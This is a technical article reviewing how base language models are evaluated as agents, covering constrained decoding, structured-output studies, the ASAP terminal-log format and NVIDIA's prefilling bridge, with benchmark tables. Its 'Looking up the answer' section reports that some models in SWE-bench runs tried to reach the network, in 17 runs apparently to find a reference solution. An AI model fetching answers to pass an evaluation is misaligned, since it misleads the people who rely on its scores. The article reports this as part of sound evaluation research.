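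In their second test, Zhang and colleagues used a setup closer to a base model. ToolkenGPT leaves LLaMA-33B's weights unchanged and trains only the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of a few new tokens, one for each tool. On 68 math problems that need 2.78 calls on average, TOOLDEC cut the tool error rate from 27.9% to zero and raised accuracy from 10.3% to 13.2%, or from seven problems solved to nine. A version that backed up and tried another token after a failed call solved ten, but took 10.39 seconds per problem, versus 5.95 for TOOLDEC. With so few problems, the differences in accuracy could easily be chance. LLaMA with a ReAct prompt and no trained embeddings solved 6%, but they did not test it with a mask.

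Another experiment suggests that a mask can shorten the prompt. An agent built on Vicuna, a chat model, had to choose among 55 functions of a movie database. With the functions' documentation in its prompt, 15% of its outputs contained the correct sequence of calls. With TOOLDEC and no documentation, 23% did, and the prompt shrank from 1,974 tokens to 880. With a base model, developers could use the saved space for demonstrations.

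### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

A model's tokens have different boundaries from a grammar's symbols, such as keywords, names and brackets. In an example from Willard and Louf, a model writes the Python code `def foo(): pass` as the tokens `d`, `ef`, ` f`, `oo(`, `):` and so on. After `def f`, an ordinary parser would take `f` for the complete name, but the next token, `oo(`, finishes the name and opens the argument list. A constrained decoder therefore has to keep track of unfinished symbols and everything they could become. After `de`, for instance, the symbol could become the keyword `def` or a name such as `default`.

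A simpler program could block every token that crosses a boundary. The model would then have to write `oo` and `(` as separate tokens. The text would be the same, but this split would have appeared much less often in the training data, so the model's next predictions might be worse. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) treats matching tokens to grammar symbols efficiently as the main difficulty of constrained decoding.

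A finite-state machine cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets, so to handle JSON objects nested to any depth, the program also needs a stack, a list that records which brackets are still open. Willard and Louf extend their method to handle such nesting. Most tool calls are shallow enough not to need a stack.

### How a mask distorts the model's choice

A mask checks whether a valid ending is possible after a token, not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model gives tool A a probability of 0.9 and tool B a probability of 0.1. Without the mask, it would complete a call to A validly 1% of the time and a call to B 50% of the time. Both tools can lead to a valid call, so the mask allows both, and the model still picks A 90% of the time.

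Now suppose that the model writes freely and the harness keeps only the valid calls:

$$P(A,\text{valid})=0.9\times0.01=0.009,\qquad P(B,\text{valid})=0.1\times0.5=0.05,$$

$$P(B\mid\text{valid})=\frac{0.05}{0.009+0.05}\approx0.85.$$

The harness would end up with B about 85% of the time, as it would if it discarded malformed outputs and sampled again until one parsed. Retrying and masking both produce valid calls, but here they favor opposite tools. Retrying would take about 17 attempts on average, because only 5.9% of the outputs are valid.

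Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When they asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

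Whether an agent should avoid this distortion depends on why calls to A are usually invalid. If the model writes the arguments in a different notation, the mask corrects the notation and keeps the model's choice of tool, whereas retrying would favor B because its syntax is more familiar. If A doesn't fit the situation and the model has no sensible values for the required fields, the mask forces it to fill them anyway. Both causes are plausible with a base model, and an evaluator may have to read the blocked continuations to tell them apart.

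### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Park and colleagues take the retry distribution as the target. They define *grammar-aligned decoding* as sampling each valid output $w$ in proportion to the probability that the model gives it:

$$Q(w)=\frac{\mathbb 1[w\text{ is valid}]\;P(w)}{\sum_{w'}\mathbb 1[w'\text{ is valid}]\;P(w')}$$

To generate such an output token by token, the program has to weight each candidate by the chance that the model would go on to finish validly:

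$$Q(a\mid x)=\frac{P(a\mid x)\;c(x,a)}{\sum_{b}P(b\mid x)\;c(x,b)}$$

Here $c(x,a)$ is the probability that the model produces a valid output when it continues freely from $x$ followed by $a$. In the example with two tools, $c$ is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. Ordinary masking replaces $c$ with 1 if a valid ending exists and 0 otherwise.

Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible. Park and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures, estimates it from repeated samples instead. It starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of $c$ along the sampled string, using the probability that the mask blocked at each step. In the binary example, the first sample might be 00000. Because the model gives this string almost no probability, the algorithm lowers its estimate for starting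 with 0 and mostly starts with 1 from then on. Its estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge on them as the samples accumulate.

The first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, and the improvement comes only with repeated sampling. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that when most continuations are invalid, the algorithm is about as slow as retrying, because the number of errors it has to discover grows exponentially with the length of the output. Most continuations are invalid when a base model is given an unfamiliar schema. In an agent run, the algorithm would also have to start again at each step, because $c$ depends on the whole context, which changes with every observation.

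Two papers try to learn the correction in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) fits a lightweight correction to 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, using the parser's state as a summary of the text so far. A checkpoint that rarely writes valid calls would supply few valid outputs to learn from. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself with reinforcement learning. With one sample per output, it beat methods that draw ten on both tasks in the comparison. On one task, a sampling method that corrects for the mask's bias scored 0.236, while taking the most likely token each time scored 0.339. Because GrammarRL changes the weights, it can't be used to measure an untuned checkpoint.

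### Whether a required format harms reasoning

A format can also hurt performance by interfering with the model's reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with structured output in five tuned models. They varied the wording of each prompt and used a second model to extract the answers, so that parsing errors would not count against either format. Their strictest condition was JSON mode, a setting from model providers, which they assumed used constrained decoding.

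Some of the drops were very large. On a task that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text, 25.2% when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.8% in JSON mode. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, it scored 76.6%, 49.3% and 29.9%. Tam and colleagues attributed the drop to 1.8% to the order of the fields. In JSON mode, every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before doing any reasoning.

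A mask that enforces a full schema can set the order of the fields. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a setting that guarantees the output matches a given schema, and most of the performance loss disappeared.

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

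Structured output helped when the model had to pick from a fixed list. In a task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Choosing a tool from a list is more like this task than like a math problem.

.txt, the company behind Outlines, disputed the study in a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that a JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with better prompts. Structured output scored 78% against 77% for unstructured output on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells the technique, but the complaint about the prompt is fair. The results are good evidence that structured output does no large harm,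 but only weak evidence that it helps, since the four-point lead on last letters amounts to six of 150 questions.

In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo agreed that the original study had major flaws and found the reply compelling, but still concluded that structure can lower scores. The order of the fields and the prompt probably matter more than the mask. All these experiments used tuned models, which saw a lot of JSON in post-training. Kurt states that masking works "perfectly well" with models that only continue text, but gives no data. Structured output may well hurt base models more, since Qin and colleagues got poor results from runs written as JSON.

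The usual remedy is to apply the mask only to the part the harness has to parse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token and then switch to constrained decoding. TOOLDEC's text mode works the same way. Tam and colleagues had tried a two-step version, in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts its answer to the required format. In most models, this scored nearly the same as free text.

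A base model may never write the trigger, as with the checkpoint that continued in prose in nearly half of Yu and colleagues' generations. The harness can limit the reasoning and then write the opening of the tool call itself, a technique known as prefilling. The model may also invent tool output in the free text, where the mask doesn't apply, so the harness still needs a stop string to catch it.

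### Repairing a malformed action afterwards

A cruder method corrects the output after the model has written it. When Zeng and colleagues collected agent runs for AgentTuning, they replaced each wrongly formatted output with the most similar action available at that step and executed that instead. They measured similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared words and phrases. GPT-4 produced most of these runs, so the malformed outputs were probably close to valid actions.

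Matching a base model's text to the action that shares the most words with it could select the wrong action. For example, if a household game offers "open fridge 1" and "go to sinkbasin 1", the model might write "There is no need to open fridge 1 again, the lettuce is at the sink." Word matching would select "open fridge 1", even though the model wrote that this was unnecessary. A mask at least uses the model's own probabilities to select the action. Word matching also requires a complete list of actions, which a text game can provide but a command line cannot.

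Both repairs turn any output into a valid action. In a game with ten possible moves, a model that produced random text would still make legal moves and might occasionally win. Scores obtained this way should therefore be compared with those of an agent that picks valid actions at random. This mattered less for Zeng and colleagues because they kept only runs that earned full reward, except on one web-navigation task.

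### What a valid call leaves open

In software repair, the guarantee covers little. A coding agent's main tool usually takes a shell command, and its schema requires a JSON object containing one string. The mask ensures that the braces and quotation marks are correct, but the model can write almost anything inside the string, including `cat dtaes.py` when the file is named `dates.py`. A stricter machine could allow only the names of existing files, much as TOOLDEC allows only the names of existing tools, but it couldn't determine which file contains the bug.

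Even valid syntax is guaranteed only if the model finishes the call. The mask permits a closing quotation mark at nearly every point in a string but never requires one. A base model that keeps writing will reach the output limit and leave the harness with an incomplete call, as happened to Yu and colleagues with their limit of 512 tokens. A schema can set a maximum length for each string, as Kurt did with 250 characters for the reasoning. This guarantees that the string ends, but a command cut off at the limit may be useless even if the JSON is valid.

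Stopping the run at the right time is even harder. A harness could leave "submit" out of the allowed tools until the model has changed a file, which would prevent the premature submissions that Qin and colleagues observed. It could also force a submission at the last step, but neither rule helps the model recognize a correct patch.

A mask can therefore raise a base checkpoint's score $B$ only by preventing failures caused by formatting. The gain will be small if nearly all calls are already valid, but it could be large if the checkpoint solves nothing because the harness can't parse its commands. The experiments described here don't show how large, because none of them ran an unmodified base checkpoint through a multi-step task with and without a mask.

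## ASAP: running the agent as text to be continued

Constrained decoding forces a base model into a format designed for tuned models. Qin and colleagues, at Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, instead changed the format to suit the base model. Their method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), presents an agent run as an unfinished document for the model to continue, with no chat template or system prompt.

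ASAP consists of a text format that resembles a terminal log, a short prefix copied from a tuned model's run on the same task, and brief hints for two common failures. It patches existing harnesses without changing the tasks or their grading.

### The log format

A run is one long text file. Headings in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting plain text, introduce the model's reasoning. XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets, mark where each command and each output begins and ends. For the invented bug about 29 February, part of a run might look like this:

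```
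## Thinking
The crash involves a date, so the parsing code is the place to look.

<bash>
grep -rn "def parse_date" src/
</bash>

<observation>
src/dates.py:41:def parse_date(text):
</observation>

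## Thinking
```

The loop works like ReAct's. Each step starts from the "Thinking" heading, and the model writes a thought and a command in a single call, with the closing `</bash>` tag as the stop string. A run ends when the model writes `<submit/>`, reaches the step limit or gets stuck repeating a command.

### The prefix

The base model takes over a log that already contains three complete steps of another model's attempt at the task. Qin and colleagues took these steps from runs by three tuned models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, picking one run at random for each task. All the base models receive the same prefix for a given task and continue from the fourth step.

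Qin and colleagues compare the prefix to the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. But ReAct's examples came from other questions, while an ASAP prefix is the start of the same run that the base model has to finish. The prefix may include steps such as listing the repository's files or opening some that look relevant.

The researchers checked that the prefixes did not directly reveal the solution, and they stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes included parts of the correct patch. They also cut observations in the prefix to 3,000 characters, perhaps 75 lines of code, while later observations can have up to 100,000.

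### Hints and settings

The first time a model tries to submit before editing any source file, the harness rejects the submission and adds a short note that at least one source file should change. If the model submits again without an edit, the harness accepts the empty patch and the run fails. The harness also blocks the first repeated command it detects and suggests a different approach, then ends the run if the model repeats the same pattern. It never suggests a particular command or edit.

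Each run has at most 30 steps of up to 2,048 tokens, so a model can write about 61,000 tokens in total. The per-step limit is four times the one that cut off nearly all generations in Yu and colleagues' test. Sampling uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts it to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

The hints can let the agent succeed where it would otherwise certainly fail, so they probably raise scores somewhat. Qin and colleagues tested variations of the format and the prefix but not of the hints, so the size of this effect is unknown.

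### Results for six base models

Qin and colleagues ran six open-weight base models eight times on every task. They used SWE-bench Verified with two open-source coding harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent searches a document collection to answer difficult research questions. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, 28 of them corrected since the previous version, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

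Each cell below gives pass@1 (%), pass@8 (%) and the number of tasks that the model solved in all eight runs.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 / 24.2 / 0 | 4.0 / 14.4 / 0 | 13.8 / 20.2 / 5 | 17.4 / 32.9 / 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 / 16 | 33.0 / 55.4 / 51 | 19.8 / 30.3 / 10 | 20.5 / 34.9 / 54 |
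| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 / 56.2 / 67 | 39.2 / 61.8 / 69 | 26.7 / 44.9 / 11 | 26.3 / 43.0 / 97 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 / 23.0 / 0 | 4.7 / 18.2 / 0 | 12.5 / 20.2 / 4 | 14.6 / 30.7 / 20 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 / 4 | 19.7 / 44.8 / 11 | 16.0 / 33.7 / 6 | 23.3 / 37.5 / 80 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 / 82 | 37.5 / 60.8 / 70 | 25.8 / 41.6 / 10 | 29.4 / 46.5 / 125 |

Every model solved some tasks in every setting. But these six models include none of the five checkpoints that scored zero in Yu and colleagues' cold-start test, so the table can't show whether those checkpoints would have solved any tasks with ASAP. Only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was in both tests, and it had already solved 20.2% without a prefix.

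Some models' scores depend heavily on the harness. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points on the same tasks when it moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands. Testing it only with SWE-agent would have underestimated its ability by at least that much. The ranking of the six models was nearly the same under both harnesses, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the top two, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, swapped places, as did the bottom two.

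Size explains little of the ranking. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* page lists 310 billion parameters for the base version, with 15 billion active for each token. The other leading model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, yet it comes close to MiMo-V2.5 everywhere. Qwen3-30B-A3B is almost the same size as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but one generation older, and its pass@1 under SWE-agent is less than a quarter of the newer model's.

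Newer models may be better at programming, but their developers may also have put more agent transcripts in the pretraining data. Qin and colleagues tested successive checkpoints from one training run and found that scores rose most at the stage that introduced such data, along with longer contexts. The line between base and tuned models is also less clear than the names suggest. The Qwen team calls Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base "pre-trained only" in its model card but adds that it trained the tokens that mark chat turns, so the model has probably seen some text in chat format.

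### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A large gap between pass@8 and the number of tasks solved in all eight runs means that a model solves many tasks occasionally but few reliably. GLM-4.5, using SWE-agent, solved 207 of the 500 tasks at least once but only four every time. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 121 at least once and none every time.

Successes are still very unevenly spread across tasks. If MiMo-V2.5 had the same 37.7% chance on every task, it would solve a given task in all eight runs with probability $0.377^8$, or about 0.04%, and we would expect only 0.2 such tasks. It solved 82 tasks in all eight runs, so this base model can solve some tasks reliably.

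Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, offer a way to judge whether this is unusually erratic. They made 60,000 runs of tuned models on SWE-bench Verified and measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate for one task is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

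When $n$ and $k$ are both eight, the average over tasks is the share of tasks that the model solves every time. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B under SWE-agent, that share is 67 of 500, or 13.4%, with a pass@1 of 34.2%. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for agentic coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4% in one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses and solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. Five successes in a row are easier than eight, so the base model seems about as consistent as a tuned model with a similar score. Part of this consistency may come from the prefix, because all runs of a task begin with the same three steps.

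### JSON, Markdown and XML

To test the format, Qin and colleagues used SWE-agent to run their two strongest models three times on each of 100 random SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 13% | 14.7% | 30% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 35% | 30.7% | 47% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38% | 38.0% | 52% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 50% | 42.0% | 59% |

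With the same weights, a change of notation raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 4.3% to 33.0%. The elicitation gap is therefore at least 28.7 points, which would have been mistaken for missing ability with a JSON harness. This is the clearest result in the study, and it makes a near-zero score from a JSON harness hard to interpret for any base model.

The differences among the better formats are less certain. With 100 tasks and three runs each, a pass@1 score has a standard error of about four points. Comparing formats on the same tasks reduces the noise, but MiMo-V2.5's four-point gain from adding Markdown to XML could still be chance. The gain is somewhat more credible because the formats rank in the same order in both models.

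Qin and colleagues attribute JSON's poor showing to the difficulty of keeping a whole run in a rigid structure. Escaping may be part of the problem. Inside a JSON string, every quotation mark needs a backslash and every line break becomes a code, so the search command in the example above turns into

```
{"command": "grep -rn \"def parse_date\" src/"}
```

A twenty-line patch needs dozens of such changes, and missing one makes the object unreadable. The model can write the command between XML tags just as it would appear in a terminal.

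A mask would not fully solve this. If the model omits the backslash before `def`, the quotation mark closes the string, and the mask then allows only text that can legally follow, so the output is a valid JSON object containing half a command. The researchers give only solve rates for the four formats, so it's unclear how many of the JSON failures were parsing errors like this and how many were valid but poor commands.

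The test also put the entire log in JSON, including the reasoning. A harness that requires JSON only for the tool call and uses ordinary text for the rest might do better than 4.3%.

### How Qwen3.5 and MiMo-V2.5 fail

Two base models with similar scores behaved differently on the same 100 tasks. In 300 runs, MiMo-V2.5 more often finished without changing anything, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B more often submitted a wrong patch.

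| Outcome | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99 | 126 |
| Empty patch | 73 | 101 |
| Patch submitted, but wrong or unusable | 128 | 73 |
| Share of non-empty patches that were correct | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| Runs that ended because of repetition | 9 | 24 |
| Wrong patches that broke something that had worked | 44 | 20 |
| Wrong patches that left the product code unchanged | 19 | 5 |
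| Median size of a wrong patch, in changed lines | 16 | 11 |

MiMo-V2.5 produced 28 fewer patches than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but 27 more correct ones, so skipping hard tasks can't be the only reason for its higher accuracy per patch.

In the failed runs, Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tended to edit the wrong layer of the code, implement only some of the required behavior or change more than it needed to, which look like failures of skill. MiMo-V2.5 often kept exploring without making an edit. Repetition accounts for at most 24 of its 101 empty patches, so most had another cause.

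If MiMo-V2.5 had submitted a patch in all 101 of those runs and been right 63.3% of the time, it would have solved 190 runs instead of 126. That is an upper estimate, because the tasks it left unpatched were probably harder. A test with a higher step limit, or with a hint to start editing after a certain number of steps, would give a better estimate.

Qin and colleagues suggest using the profiles to choose training data. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would get examples that favor small, correct patches, and MiMo-V2.5 would get runs that move promptly from a search to an edit. They did not train either model this way.

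### Looking up the answer

The fixes for the issues in SWE-bench Verified are public, so an agent with internet access could download them. Qin and colleagues scanned the commands in 24,000 runs, 4,000 from each of the six models, for attempts to reach the network. They found attempts in 144 runs (0.6%). In 17 of those, the model appeared to be looking for a reference solution, and another 41 involved external documentation.

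Qwen3-30B-A3B tried to reach the network in 86 runs, the most of any model, and apparently looked for a solution in nine, or 0.23% of all its runs. Even if all nine succeeded only because of the lookup, its pass@1 would be just 0.23 percentage points too high.

The audit rules out one kind of cheating fairly convincingly, but it can't detect a fix that a model memorized during pretraining, which is a more serious concern for base models that learned from large amounts of public code. The audit also doesn't cover information that reaches the model through the prefix.

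### What the prefix gives away

The prefix comes from a more capable model working on the same task, so it may supply knowledge of the task as well as the format. Qin and colleagues measured the prefix's total effect on the 100-task sample by giving the models zero, one or three steps.

| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 41% | 28.0% | 46% |
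| 1 | 27.7% | 43% | 32.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 50% | 42.0% | 59% |

Both models can start from the task statement alone. With no prefix, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept almost three quarters of its score and MiMo-V2.5 kept two thirds. The objection therefore concerns the 9 and 14 points they lost, respectively. These two models are the strongest of the six, and weaker ones might depend on the prefix much more.

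For the 29 February bug, a tuned model might use its first three steps to list the files, search for the date parser and open `dates.py`. The base model would then start with the faulty function already in its context. The prefix would contain no patch, but finding the right place in a large repository is a substantial part of the job.

Bjarnason and colleagues show how much can depend on such early choices. They ran Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on an issue in the code that Django, a Python web framework, uses to split results into pages. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, and patched the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task. An ASAP prefix makes these opening choices for the base model.

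One step is enough to show the model every element of the format: a heading, a thought, a command and an observation. If the prefix taught only the format, the first step should help most. In the ablation, the first step added 12 successes in 300 runs for MiMo-V2.5, and the next two added 30, or 15 each. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the first added 11 and the next two added 16, or 8 each. Only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shows the expected decline. The results are noisy, so this pattern is weak evidence, and a base model may also need to see a format several times before it copies it reliably.

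Qin and colleagues respond to the objection by pointing out that the prefixes reveal no patch, which rules out the simplest way of giving away the solution. But they acknowledge that the steps may offer some guidance on the task, and showing the model where to look is a form of such guidance.

Their other answer is a test with new prefixes, which GLM-5.3-Flash generated for the same 100 tasks. Pass@1 rose by 1.0 point for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 2.3 points for MiMo-V2.5, while pass@3 fell by 2 and 3 points. Changes this small are what chance alone would produce. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs on all 500 tasks. If the noise here is similar, the difference between two averages of three runs on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of

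$$1.5\times\sqrt{\tfrac{500}{100}}\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\approx 2.7\text{ points}.$$

The test shows that scores don't depend on the quirks of one set of prefixes. But it does little to answer the objection, because capable tuned models produced both sets while working on the same tasks. Those models would probably open many of the same files, so both sets could reveal the same amount.

A bias that helped all base models equally would not change their ranking. Qin and colleagues note that MiMo-V2.5 stayed ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at every prefix length, and that four of the six models kept their order after light fine-tuning. But the prefix ablation includes only two models, so it tests only one ordering. MiMo-V2.5's lead also grew from 4 points without a prefix to 9 with a three-step prefix, which suggests that the prefix may help some models more than others.

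The other benchmarks raise the same problem, and the researchers report no results for them without a prefix. The problem could be worse in BrowseComp-Plus, where the main difficulty is finding the right document. A good search query in the second step of the prefix might bring that document into the context before the base model has done anything.

A prefix from a different task would separate the two effects. Let $S_0$ be the score with no prefix, $S_{\text{other}}$ the score with three steps from an unrelated task and $S_{\text{same}}$ the score with ASAP's usual prefix. Then

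$$S_{\text{same}}-S_0=(S_{\text{other}}-S_0)+(S_{\text{same}}-S_{\text{other}}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from seeing the format, and the second is the gain from information about the task. Qin and colleagues measured only the left side.

A base model that reads three steps about one repository may keep working on it, so the unrelated run in this experiment would have to end with a submission before the new task begins, as ReAct's demonstrations do. It would be simpler to stay in the right repository but fill the prefix with uninformative commands, such as printing the Python version or the current directory. The two models should still score about 33% and 42% if the format explains the whole gain, and fall back toward 24% and 28% if information about the task explains it.

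The main results already used eight runs on all 500 tasks. At that scale, such a comparison would have less than one point of noise, so it could measure how much of a 9- or 14-point gain came from each of the two causes. For now, the scores without a prefix are the safer estimate of what these two models can do unaided.

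## NVIDIA's bridge: connecting a base model to an unmodified agent

Qin and colleagues patched each harness to suit a base model. Yu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, left the agent program unchanged and put a translator between it and the model. The agent sends the same request it would send to a tuned model and gets an ordinary tool call back, while the base model only continues plain text.

NVIDIA's researchers built this bridge for a test in which the base model takes over another model's run just before the step that fixes the bug. Most of their measurements therefore come from prompts that already contain competent work. They also tested six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified from a cold start, with only the task statement, and five solved nothing.

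### One request through the bridge

Suppose an agent is working on the crash on 29 February and has already found the faulty line. Its next request contains the tool definitions, the standing instructions, the bug report, and all earlier calls and results. The bridge then does the following:

1. It turns the request into a transcript, with a plain label such as "User:" or "Tool Result:" before each message. The labels are ordinary words, so the base model doesn't need to know any chat template.
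2. It adds a *steer*, a last system message that declares the investigation finished and requests a single edit to the code already in the repository.
3. It adds a *primer*, the label that comes before every tool call in the transcript.
4. It writes the first characters of the tool call, and the base model continues from there.
5. It puts those characters back in front of the model's output, parses the result and returns it to the agent as a native tool call.

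The agent runs the command and includes the output in its next request. In the invented case, the end of the prompt and the model's continuation might look like this:

| Part | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Steer | The investigation is complete. Make one edit to the existing source. | Bridge |
| Primer | `Assistant (tool call):` | Bridge |
| Prefill | `[{"` | Bridge |
| Continuation | `type": "function", "function": {"name": "bash", "arguments": "{\"command\": \"sed -i 's/day > 28/day > 29/' src/dates.py\"}"}}]` | Base model |

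The prefill has to match the format the agent parses. `[{"` opens a JSON list of tool calls, which suits the agent Yu and colleagues used on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks (not the DeepSWE-preview model). Their agent for SWE-bench Verified reads its command from a fenced code block, so the bridge opens a code fence instead. EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic* documents the same two options for a loop modeled on mini-SWE-agent, the small harness the SWE-bench team uses to compare models with only a command line. The loop uses function calls by default and falls back to fenced blocks for models that don't support them.

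A fenced block is much easier for a base model to write because it needs no escaping. In the JSON version, the arguments are a string inside another JSON object, so the search for `"def parse_date"` would need three backslashes before each quotation mark. JSON logs did badly in ASAP, so parse rates measured on the DeepSWE agent may be lower than the same checkpoints would get with fenced blocks.

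No other model repairs the output. A tuned model that fixed broken JSON might also fix a broken command, and the score would then partly reflect that model's ability.

Besides helping with the format, the steer prompts the base model to stop exploring and start editing. An agent normally has to decide for itself when to do that, and MiMo-V2.5 often failed to make this transition in ASAP. Without the steer, the base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug. The steer is accurate when the base model takes over at the point where another model made its fix, but it would be false at the first step of a cold start, because nobody has investigated anything yet.

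### What prefilling fixed

When Yu and colleagues first tried the primer without a prefill, one checkpoint continued in prose in 47.9% of generations, and in over half of those it invented a tool result or user turn. It was extending the whole transcript, including the parts that should come from the user and the computer.

Adding the steer didn't solve this. Of the generations that still failed to parse, 79% repeated the steer as another system message. This is a reasonable prediction for a base model, since a document that has just given an instruction under a label may well give another.

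Prefilling makes such continuations much less likely, because text that follows `[{"` is nearly always JSON. Unlike constrained decoding, it doesn't block any tokens, so the model can still go wrong after the first few characters. But it also doesn't require access to token probabilities, only a server that will continue raw text.

To measure the effect, the researchers sampled 48 generations with a prefill and 48 without, at eight points in DeepSWE runs.

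| Outcome | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Valid action | 27% | 50% |
| Edit to the repository | 10% | 27% |
| Steer repeated | 19% | 8% |

Valid actions rose from 13 to 24 and edits from 5 to 13. If the generations were independent, each increase would be a little over two standard errors. But the generations came from only eight prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. Prefilling very probably helps, but the test doesn't show that it doubles the parse rate in general.

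Half the outputs were still unusable. A mask that started from the same opening characters could have forced the rest of each output into valid JSON, but Yu and colleagues don't report testing the two together.

Prefilling can also cause failures. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that act by writing programs in a special-purpose language, normally delivered as an argument of a tool call. When the harness prefilled the start of the program instead, three tuned open-weight models did substantially worse. Each solved at most one of 32 terminal tasks and none of 32 software tasks, and between 10 and 17 runs in each set ended in a fatal error. A common cause was the models writing their marker for hidden reasoning inside the program. A base model has not been trained to open its answers with such a marker, so it is less likely to fail this way. Comparing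 base and tuned models through the same prefilled interface may therefore be unfair. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by forwarding the agent's requests to tuned models unchanged.

### Instruction order, length and planning

Three other changes had large effects on the parse rate.

| Change | Parse rate before | Parse rate after | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer placed after the primer instead of before it | Not given | 12% | Not given |
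| Output limit raised from 512 to 1,024 tokens | 68% | 80% | Not given |
| Short plan sampled before the action | 56% | 38% | Not given |

The first result occurs because, when the steer comes last, the prompt no longer ends at the start of a tool call, and the model continues from a system message instead. The bridge supplies the same information in both cases, but a base model is very sensitive to the text immediately before its first token.

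The figures for the output limit are harder to reconcile with the parse rate, since 95% of generations hit the 512-token limit but 68% could be parsed. Many generations may have contained a complete call and then kept going. The researchers disabled stop strings for the JSON agent, so nothing would have ended its output after the first call. They kept stop strings for the agent that reads fenced blocks, and describe them as essential there. The two figures may also come from different samples.

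A prefill leaves no room for a thought, because the model's first token is already inside the action. So the researchers tried a two-step version, in which the model wrote a short plan before the bridge opened the tool call. The parse rate fell by 18 points, which is the most surprising result given how much PaLM gained from writing thoughts in ALFWorld. The researchers suspect that the plan gave the checkpoint more transcript to continue, which made it less likely to act.

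ASAP's models also write a thought before each command, with good results. One difference is that every earlier step in an ASAP log follows this pattern, so a command naturally follows a thought. The bridge inserted its plan into another agent's transcript, which may not have had a plan before each call. The test also measured only whether an action was readable, so planning could still have raised the number of solved tasks if it made the readable actions much better.

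These percentages come from separate measurements, so the gains can't be added up. With prefilling, the reported parse rates are 50%, 56%, 68% and 80% in different comparisons, and only the prefilling test has a stated sample. No single number describes how often a base model produces a valid call through the bridge.

### Why a parse failure is not a failed attempt

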